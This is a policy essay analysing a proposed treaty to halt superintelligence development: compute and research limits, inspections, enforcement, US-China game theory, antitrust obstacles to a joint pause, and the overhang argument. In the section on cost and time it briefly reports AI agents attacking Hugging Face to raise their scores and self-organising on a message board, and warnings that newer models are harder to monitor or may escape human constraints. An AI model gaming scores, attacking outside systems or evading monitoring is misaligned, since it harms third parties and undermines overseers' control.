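| MIRI's draft treaty | 3× | 4.2 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 3.9 (2.4–10.7) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2–50×) | 2.0 (1.2–6.6) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20× (2–200×) | 1.5 (0.9–6.6) |

All of these numbers are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and produced estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, using a method it describes as quite unreliable. Ho reports an argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one of his own papers found.

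The fast estimates may also exaggerate the danger to a halt. MIRI's figure measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Part of that saving can come from training a small model on a stronger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute. A developer violating the halt could use existing models in this way to rebuild today's frontier, but could not build a superintelligence this way because there is none to copy from.

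A limit on compute might itself slow research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

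Much AI research needs relatively little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models and found that researchers limited to eight H100 chips could still have made half of them. The transformer's inventors trained their original model on eight older chips in a few days, although the design's value became clear only later, in much larger training runs. Chip shortages haven't stopped progress in China either. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, against 30.8 million on better chips for a comparable American model, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

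Fixed compute limits are therefore likely to become much less effective in perhaps two to four years. They might be enough for a short pause, but a halt lasting decades would need limits on research.

### What would be illegal, and for how many people

The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training across scattered sites or getting round the compute limits;
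- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Officials would classify each restricted project as either prohibited or "controlled", meaning it may continue under monitoring. Funding, teaching, hosting or publishing prohibited research would also be illegal. Research for particular applications would stay legal, including drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots built for specific tasks.

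The boundary between legal and illegal research would be hard to draw. A technique that lets a drug-discovery model learn from less data might do the same for a chatbot. In safety research, a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more capable. Officials could also redraw the boundary later, which might make a legal project illegal halfway through.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds may be critical to frontier work. The top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, the main chip companies employ about a million, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A regime that closely monitored only the leading companies' researchers would be small, but it would miss outsiders with new ideas.

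Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would stretch 4.2 years to 42 years, or 20 years at Ho's faster rate. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers now duplicate much of one another's work. Even so, an imperfectly enforced ban could gain a lot of time as long as humans do the research. If AI systems can do it, the number of willing researchers no longer matters much, and a violator needs only a capable model and some hidden chips.

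### How inspectors would check

American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the researcher's home government could supervise. They would also track where these people worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher lists 28 possible checks and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be best at exposing secret projects. Rewards might encourage people to report such projects. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers but not pay them, partly because other states might see rewards as bribes to betray one's country.

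For organisations that inspectors already know about, Scher prefers automated review of their code, which could flag a violation without revealing trade secrets to foreign officials. The reviewing AI would have to be trustworthy and hard to trick.

The list of approved training methods would be one of the more useful checks. If a secret team invented a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, it would need a large cluster to get much out of the algorithm, and inspectors at most large clusters would check the code for unfamiliar methods. The team could still use the algorithm at a hidden site, so this check depends on how well the search for chips works.

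### What earlier restrictions achieved

The precedents have a mixed record, and Scher and colleagues point out that they show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work for AI.

Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Courts have never settled whether this "born secret" doctrine violates free speech, because the government dropped its main test case in 1979. Secrecy didn't stop the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built weapons outside it. That is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence with four exceptions would be a total failure if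 MIRI is right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

Nuclear controls also had the advantage of targeting a rare, detectable material. Cryptography, which consists only of knowledge and software, was harder to control. The United States regulated it as a weapon until 1996 and placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents, yet strong encryption spread around the world. AI falls between the two, since its ideas are easy to copy but using them requires chips.

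States declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The convention was less successful at stopping deliberate cheating. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later blamed its forces for further chemical attacks.

Biology provides both the most hopeful precedent and the most worrying one. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which suggests that AI researchers might accept limits if they had similar fears about their own work. But the biologists relaxed their rules within a few years, when the feared accidents did not happen. The Soviet Union joined a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. The treaty had no inspections, and Western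 governments learned the scale of the programme only after a whistleblower, a senior scientist, defected in 1989, more than a decade after the treaty took effect.

### From export controls to military strikes

The draft's enforcement measures become steadily harsher:

1. Members refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. They could also stop those countries from renting chips or using AI models remotely.
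2. A member that suspects a violation demands an explanation. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to answer it.
3. The Executive Council can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members can also freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

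The attacker must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat is gone. It may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

The draft has a dangerous gap between its third and fourth steps. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Under the draft, a government also needs the council's consent to inspect a suspicious building. But a single member with "credible evidence" may launch a Protective Action, which can include bombing the building, and the council reviews it only afterwards.

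Evidence that seems credible can also be wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed. A hidden data centre would be harder to identify than a weapons plant. Scher and colleagues cite other attacks as precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. In those cases, powerful states attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. Sanctions on North Korea, which has built nuclear weapons, have not ended its programme.

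Export controls and sanctions could probably restrain a small country that depends on imported chips. Nobody could safely bomb data centres in China or the United States, because the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Barnett (2026) replies in *The Closing Window* that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI programmes would probably be frightened enough to enforce the ban on others. That seems plausible in the first years of a ban, but after a decade without a disaster, a threat to risk nuclear war over a training run would be much less believable.

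### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that abandons the treaty would need to build the forbidden system, and therefore how long others have to stop it. Diplomacy and sanctions take months or years, so if breakout takes weeks, only force is fast enough.

Keeping AI chips shortens the warning before a violator could build superintelligence. A state without chips would need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, while a state with large data centres would only need to expel the inspectors and start training. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good inspections and political will can make up for the shorter warning. How short it would be is unknown, because nobody knows how much more research superintelligence needs.

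*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that secretly tries to catch up during a pause. In the model, the rival starts six months behind, and the world's compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the rival would need 12 months to reach the paused leader. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more chips. In the main example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, after which deterring such an attempt costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months.

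Gan presents these figures as an illustration rather than a forecast, and the model puts no limits on compute growth. MIRI's draft would ban research into better chips, which should slow that growth, but it would let factories keep making chips under monitoring. The result raises a serious concern about any plan that freezes AI capabilities while letting data centres multiply.

The draft's rules on withdrawal have the same weakness. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, but a government leaving in order to race has no reason to do either. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop development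 by withholding them. Either scheme would give the remaining members a response short of war, but each country would have to give a rival the power to shut down part of its economy.

### Whether the cure concentrates power

A government enforcing this treaty would know where the chips are, what they run, and where the leading researchers work. It could punish people for publishing ideas. An honest government might use these powers only against dangerous AI, but a later one could use them against dissidents or against companies that support the opposition. Scher lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance as major risks if the checks lack safeguards.

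Another concern is that the United States and China, the first members of the international body's Executive Council, could rewrite rules that bind everyone else. Amendments take effect when the council agrees to them, and other states may only make recommendations. The council would also judge complaints that a member had misused force. The treaty has no expiry date.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is far more likely to end in tyranny. They write that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. They add that governments already conduct surveillance, inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse.

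The reply is partly fair. MIRI's warning about people who control a superintelligence may seem odd, since MIRI expects one to obey nobody, but the argument covers both outcomes. If alignment fails, everyone dies, and if it succeeds, a few people may hold unlimited power. A critic who worries about tyranny therefore can't assume that racing avoids it. Abuse of a research ban would also be easier to reverse than rule by people with an obedient superintelligence.

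However, "far greater" is a stronger claim than MIRI's own earlier analysis supports. In that analysis, Barnett and Scher rated the danger of lock-in the same for a halt as for lightly regulated private development. The reply also compares the treaty with a race, but many critics of a halt want several supervised developers, none of which could dominate the others. To answer them, MIRI would have to show that supervision would fail to keep power divided.

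Better drafting could remove some of the danger. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and that automated checks could report only violations. Making the agreement expire unless members renewed it would also help, though it would give impatient governments a regular opportunity to end the halt. None of these changes would protect people whose own government ignores its courts.

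### How a halt could fail

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The table gives his ratings for six of them. The warning signs are inferences from how the inspections would work.

| Failure | Speed | What officials might notice | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips accumulate | Slow | Sales records that don't match the register | With difficulty |
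| Algorithms keep improving | Slow | Small, legal models that score higher every year | Almost impossible |
| States stop accepting inspections | Slow | Delays and refused visits, probably at military sites first | Yes |
| A new kind of AI needs little compute | Sudden | Perhaps nothing until the system works | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model leaks | Sudden | Copies online, or evidence of a theft | Almost impossible |
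| The United States and China go to war | Sudden | A collapse in diplomatic contact | With difficulty |

A halt that fails slowly would leave evidence, but there is no clear threshold at which officials would know it had stopped working. For example, nobody knows how many hidden chips are too many. Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return and concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible for measures that impose little burden, such as tracking chips, but less persuasive for more burdensome ones, because the same uncertainty would justify acting at almost any time.

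A leak would be especially hard to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during training and have no reliable way to prove that they deleted every one. If the model could also spread by itself, governments might consider shutting down the internet, and Barnett doubts that even this would be enough.

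Suspicion alone could also end a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who fear a secret foreign project may have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence first. A few missing chips and a refused inspection might be enough to restart the race, even if no secret project existed.

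## Reaching agreement among rival companies and states

Advocates of a halt most often hear the objection that whichever company or country stops first hands the lead to someone less careful. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described an industry in which everyone might be safer if all developers slowed down together, but any developer that slows alone risks defeat. Scher and colleagues largely accept this account of the companies. They cite Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he joined the race because it would go ahead without him.

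### Which game the developers are playing

Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the winner gets. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to stop or to race towards superintelligence. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and −16 represents human extinction.

| A | B | If the winner controls superintelligence | If superintelligence kills everyone | If there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone |
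|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Stops | Races | 0, 4 | −16, −16 | −1.6, 2.0 |
| Races | Stops | 4, 0 | −16, −16 | 2.0, −1.6 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | −16, −16 | −0.7, −0.7 |

If the winner controls superintelligence, A does better by racing whether B stops or races. A gets a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if B stops, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither has much reason to keep a promise to stop unless it is enforced.

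If superintelligence would kill everyone, two rival developers gain nothing by racing to build it, and each would want to stop even if the other weren't competing. Some danger remains, because a developer who is sure the other will race loses nothing by racing too. But neither has a reason to cheat on an agreement to stop, so they mainly need to convince each other that they both understand that superintelligence would kill everyone.

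Most people's beliefs fall between these extremes. At a 10 per cent risk, A would rather stop than race if B stops (3 against 2), but if B races, A would rather race too (−0.7 against −1.6). Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two stable outcomes, one where both developers stop and one where both race. Which one they reach depends on whether each can see that the other has stopped, so inspections matter more here than punishments.

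With these payoffs, a developer racing alone can expect 4 − 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of extinction. That is less than the 3 it would get from a joint stop if *p* is above 5 per cent. The threshold is lower for someone who rates extinction as worse than −16. So a person's beliefs about alignment largely determine which game they think the developers are playing, and two people who accept the same facts about the race can still disagree about whether a deal could last.

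The table omits the objection's point about careful and careless developers. Suppose A's methods carry a 5 per cent risk, B's carry 25 per cent, and each has an even chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 15 per cent while both race, and it rises to 25 per cent if A drops out. If these figures are right, A has a good argument for continuing, but every developer can make the same argument. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and so each concludes that it should keep going. Most of them must be wrong about being the most careful. The argument also fails if A's presence makes B hurry, or if nobody's methods work, as MIRI expects.

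Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy draws others into the race to build more capable AI as well as the race to the top, and that Anthropic's own standards are still woefully inadequate. Amodei's approach could plausibly spread a good testing method, but it seems unlikely to persuade a competitor to stop developing advanced AI.

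### How much time a stop would buy

The objection is more serious if the next developer is close behind, and the gaps among the leading companies are small. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. Favaro and Clark wrote in June, in a passage that Felstead quotes, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is".

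The United States seems to be months ahead of China. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's top models were several months or more behind. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack put the American lead in research at a few months.

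Two independent measures compare published open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI reported in October that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. Neither measure includes systems that companies have built but not released, so the gap between laboratories could be larger or smaller.

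| Who stops | Who could carry on | Time before someone catches up |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Its American competitors | Very little |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | About three to seven months |
| The United States and China, without enforcing the halt elsewhere | The next most advanced country | A couple of years, according to MIRI |
| Nearly every state, with enforcement | Hidden projects | As long as enforcement works |

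These are only the times until a rival draws level. The rival would then still have to develop superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long that would take. An American pause might also slow Chinese companies, since they would have no newer American models to learn from. But theft could shorten all these times. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase most of it overnight by stealing a model's weights or training on its answers.

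In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argued in the same essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If that lead is three to seven months, his plan falls five to 21 months short of the extra year or two.

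Amodei hopes that export controls will lengthen the American lead over China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* covers a policy paper in which Anthropic admits that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence. The paper describes a scenario where closing loopholes in the controls produces a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would just about cover Amodei's year or two. But Anthropic is arguing for those controls, and its scenario depends on stopping smuggling and remote access to American chips, neither of which the United States has managed so far. Lifland thinks even this lead would be far too short, and concludes that the United States will probably need a deal with China.

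Parrack is more optimistic about slowing down alone, because he thinks the real American advantage is in compute, at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because extra experiments bring diminishing returns. If American companies stood still until China had closed a six-month gap, then resumed at 1.9 times China's speed, they would gain nine-tenths of a month on China every month and regain their lead in a little under seven months.

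This is a good reply to the claim that any delay would lose the race for ever. It assumes that export controls hold, that nobody steals the models, and that China doesn't build something decisive in the meantime. It also applies only to short delays, since China could develop its own chip industry during a halt lasting decades. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has pointed out that by the time slowing down matters most, AI systems may be doing the research so quickly that cutting compute by a factor of five or ten gains little calendar time.

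### Whether China would agree

In his January essay, Amodei argued that stopping is impossible. He thinks powerful AI is simple enough to build, given the data and compute, that somebody will build it. If companies in democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he expects that authoritarian countries would carry on. Because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a deal, he couldn't see "how we could possibly convince them to stop". He proposed instead to deny those countries chips for a few years and use the time to build more carefully while still winning comfortably. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read this as a commitment to racing.

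Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay, including its warnings, but he thought the United States and China could verify and enforce a deal to slow down. He wrote that the most valuable deals would probably be harder to enforce than the easiest arms-control treaties, but still doable. Some useful deals would be very easy to enforce, such as one in which each side destroys a large share of its chips. He did not expect enough political will for any of this, though he thought a reasonable American government would pursue it strongly.

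Greenblatt and Amodei are therefore making different claims. The evidence on inspections suggests that they could probably cover the great majority of large data centres, which is more enforcement than Amodei allowed for in January. They couldn't rule out a hidden cluster, but this matters much more for a halt lasting decades than for a slowdown lasting two years. Greenblatt therefore seems right about slowing down, though Amodei's doubts are stronger when applied to the halt that MIRI wants.

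Amodei has since moved some way towards Greenblatt's position. In September he said that an agreement with China would have to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic, according to Geoffrey Douglas's *AI: Between Two Monsters* (2026), a hostile column in The Patriot Post. The standard is demanding, but in setting it he accepted that some agreement might meet it. In November he still called stopping or pausing infeasible, while supporting American talks with China and tighter export controls.

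Those two policies may undermine each other. Greenblatt worried that American talk of using AI to overpower authoritarian states gives those states more reason to race and less to gain from a deal. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw both American calls for a slowdown and American opposition to one as ways of containing China. Bauschard cited a 2025 warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

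US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes the opposite view, claiming that Beijing is interested in AI guardrails because the United States is ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Both views could be partly right, because a modest US lead may persuade China to negotiate, but an attempt to make that lead overwhelming could discourage it from doing so.

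China may also have less interest in superintelligence than the race objection implies. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for human-level general AI and mostly want to use existing AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin flatly rejects the belief that China would keep racing if the United States slowed. If they are right, China would give up less in a halt than Amodei supposes, because MIRI's draft treaty leaves existing AI in use. But Chan was describing official goals, and Chinese companies may have their own. A government with little interest in superintelligence while it is behind might also reconsider if the United States stopped.

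MIRI responds to Greenblatt's pessimism by arguing that political will follows from understanding the danger. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they know more about the risks and conclude that only coordination can avoid them. They think the United States and China could attract nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could sanction those that still refused. In terms of the payoff table, MIRI wants to convince every government that superintelligence would kill everyone, so that no government wants to win the race to build it.

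That argument relies heavily on leaders' understanding of the danger. Amodei has studied the danger for longer than almost any politician and still opposes a halt. Leaders who heard all of MIRI's arguments might well conclude that the risk is 10 per cent. But that is enough to produce an assurance game, in which both sides would stop if they could check on each other. MIRI's treaty therefore depends on both great powers taking the risk seriously at about the same time, even if they don't share MIRI's near-certainty. If only one takes it seriously, the other will see a chance to win.

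### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

Companies could in principle make a deal sooner than states, since there are fewer of them and several of their leaders say they want to slow down, but American competition law makes such a deal risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, notably agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

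He compares several versions of the 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing, in which a dangerous test result at one company leads others to stop work on similar models:

- Each company decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, but a company that pauses alone achieves little.
- The companies sign a formal agreement. This could work, but a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output.
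- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

An effective pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Companies couldn't count on safety as an antitrust defence. An engineers' association once tried to justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to consider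 years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who aren't bound by federal decisions about whom to prosecute.

Antitrust regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of a pause agreed among competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's worries may be sincere but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A pause that froze every company in its present position would protect the leader, whatever its motives. Felstead doesn't want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Congress could solve the problem more cleanly by requiring developers to stop at stated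 thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, but Felstead considers such a law unlikely in the near term.

Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a voluntary pause but hardly to MIRI's treaty, which governments would impose. Companies' promises to pause if others also pause are less useful than they sound, because antitrust law makes it hard for the companies to arrange a joint pause themselves. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

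So far, the companies have mostly made parallel promises. After Amodei offered outside evaluators access to Anthropic, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind made similar offers, according to Douglas. None of these offers requires a company to slow down. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued that delaying American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. If Meta held to that position, the others would face the original dilemma again.

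### What governments agreed to in 2026, and what they only said

None of the year's international agreements obliges a government to stop or slow frontier AI. The most practical step was a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. It followed a May summit in Beijing where, Lawder reported, the two sides discussed guardrails and planned a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. They arranged further talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side. Beforehand, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warned against expecting a treaty but urged both governments to start discussing loss of control and how to moderate the speed of development.

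Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to establish the hotline and encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, and MIRI's staged plan for reaching a treaty includes secure lines of communication early on. But a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. That would come much closer to laying the groundwork for a halt, but it is only a recommendation so far.

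The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Amodei describes it, sets no limit on AI development. He writes that it advocated steps across the industry similar to his own commitment to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with much the same access as its staff. This closer inspection of American companies would help a government enforce a limit later.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, contains promises, but they are weak. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, whose agreement a halt would need first, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

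The United Nations produced more statements than commitments. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, reports that in the third week of September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

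On 23 November, Guterres went further and called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can't require them to do it, and the United States can veto any binding resolution in the Security Council. Douglas reported that Trump had said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and Qi reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would cause the country to lose its edge over China.

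In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit China to anything, and a government that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in persuading the leading country to slow down. But it is evidence against the assumption that Chinese leaders would never see the danger. American negotiators could test how serious China is by proposing a small, verifiable step, such as advance notice of each country's largest training runs.

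## Counting the costs of a halt

Some critics think a halt could leave the world worse off than continued development, even if Washington and Beijing agreed to it and the inspections worked. Unused chips and methods might build up and cause a dangerous jump in capabilities when the halt ended, which is known as an overhang. People would die waiting for cures that superintelligence could have found, and the ban might never end. The overhang argument applies mostly to short pauses, since these usually leave chip-making and research running. The fear of a permanent ban applies mostly to long halts. Lost benefits count against both, roughly in proportion to the length of the delay.

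### How large a jump a pause would store up

AI Impacts' December 2023 post *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains the worry by imagining a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities, which governments then lift completely. Hardware would keep improving during the ban, so once it ended, developers could immediately train models with much more compute than before.

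Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 4 times as much after five years, 16 times as much after ten and 256 times as much after twenty. If better methods also cut the compute needed for the same result threefold each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, they would reduce it by a factor of 243 over five years (3⁵). Together, the two trends would cut the cost of that result by a factor of 972 over five years (4 × 243).

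Ordinarily, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year and methods improve about threefold, for a combined gain of about 15-fold a year. A factor of 972 is therefore equivalent to about two and a half years of ordinary progress (ln 972 ÷ ln 15), and it could all come in one training run.

| What continues during a five-year pause | Gain when it ends | Ordinary progress in the jump |
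|---|---|---|
| Better chips only | 4× | 0.5 years |
| Better methods only | 243× | 2.0 years |
| Both | 972× | 2.5 years |
| Both, and companies buy chips as fast as they do now | About 760,000× | 5 years |
| Research at a tenth of its present speed, no better chips | 1.7× | 0.2 years |

The fourth row is an extreme case. Companies would still want chips to run existing models, but they would have less reason to build enormous data centres if they couldn't train new models in them. Even in that row, AI ends up no more capable than it would have been without a pause, and the danger is that it gets there suddenly.

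Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps. After a large jump, developers couldn't rely on the previous, well-tested generation of models to help check the new one. She sees such a jump as the main reason to expect only one chance to get a critical system right.

Governments could make the jump smaller by lifting a pause in stages. Belrose replies that developers would still gain compute faster than they would have without the pause. She also doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule while countries outside the pause were catching up.

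### Whether the jump outweighs the time gained

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* also argues that safety researchers need access to advancing models. A pause in September 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 or weaker systems, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. She was optimistic about alignment because engineers can read and change every weight in a neural network, whereas parents and teachers can't see inside a child's brain. She also expected training to remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan wouldn't improve a model's scores.

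The incidents of 2026 count against that last step. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get better scores, so training that rewards scores might strengthen this tendency instead of removing it. But the same incident supports her main claim, since researchers confined to GPT-4 could hardly have watched more than a thousand agents organise themselves on a message board. However, AISI has warned that newer models are harder to monitor, so researchers may learn less from each new generation than from the last.

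A rough calculation can show how much better research with stronger models would have to be for a pause to do harm. Suppose a dangerous system is three years of ordinary progress away.

- With no pause, researchers have three years, and they work with steadily stronger models throughout.
- With a five-year pause during which chips and methods improve, the dangerous system arrives after about 5.5 years. Researchers have models stronger than today's for only the last half-year.
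- With a five-year halt that also freezes chips and slows research to a tenth of its speed, they have about 7.8 years, and stronger models for the last 2.8.

The leaky pause adds five years of work on today's models and takes away about 2.5 years of work on stronger ones. It does net harm if a year with stronger models is worth more than two years with today's. The tight halt also adds five years but takes away only 0.2, so it does net harm only if a year with stronger models is worth more than about 25 years with today's. This comparison leaves out the effect of a sudden jump on everyone who isn't a safety researcher, and it treats every year with today's models as equally useful, and likewise every year with stronger ones.

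*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on LessWrong, points out that people use "overhang" for several claims, including that a pause would do more harm than good and, more weakly, that it would help less than it seems to. The arithmetic clearly supports the weaker claim. If chips and methods keep improving during a pause, the jump in capabilities afterward cancels about half of the delay, so a six-month pause would delay progress by about three months. The stronger claim depends on how much safety research benefits from better models, which nobody has measured well.

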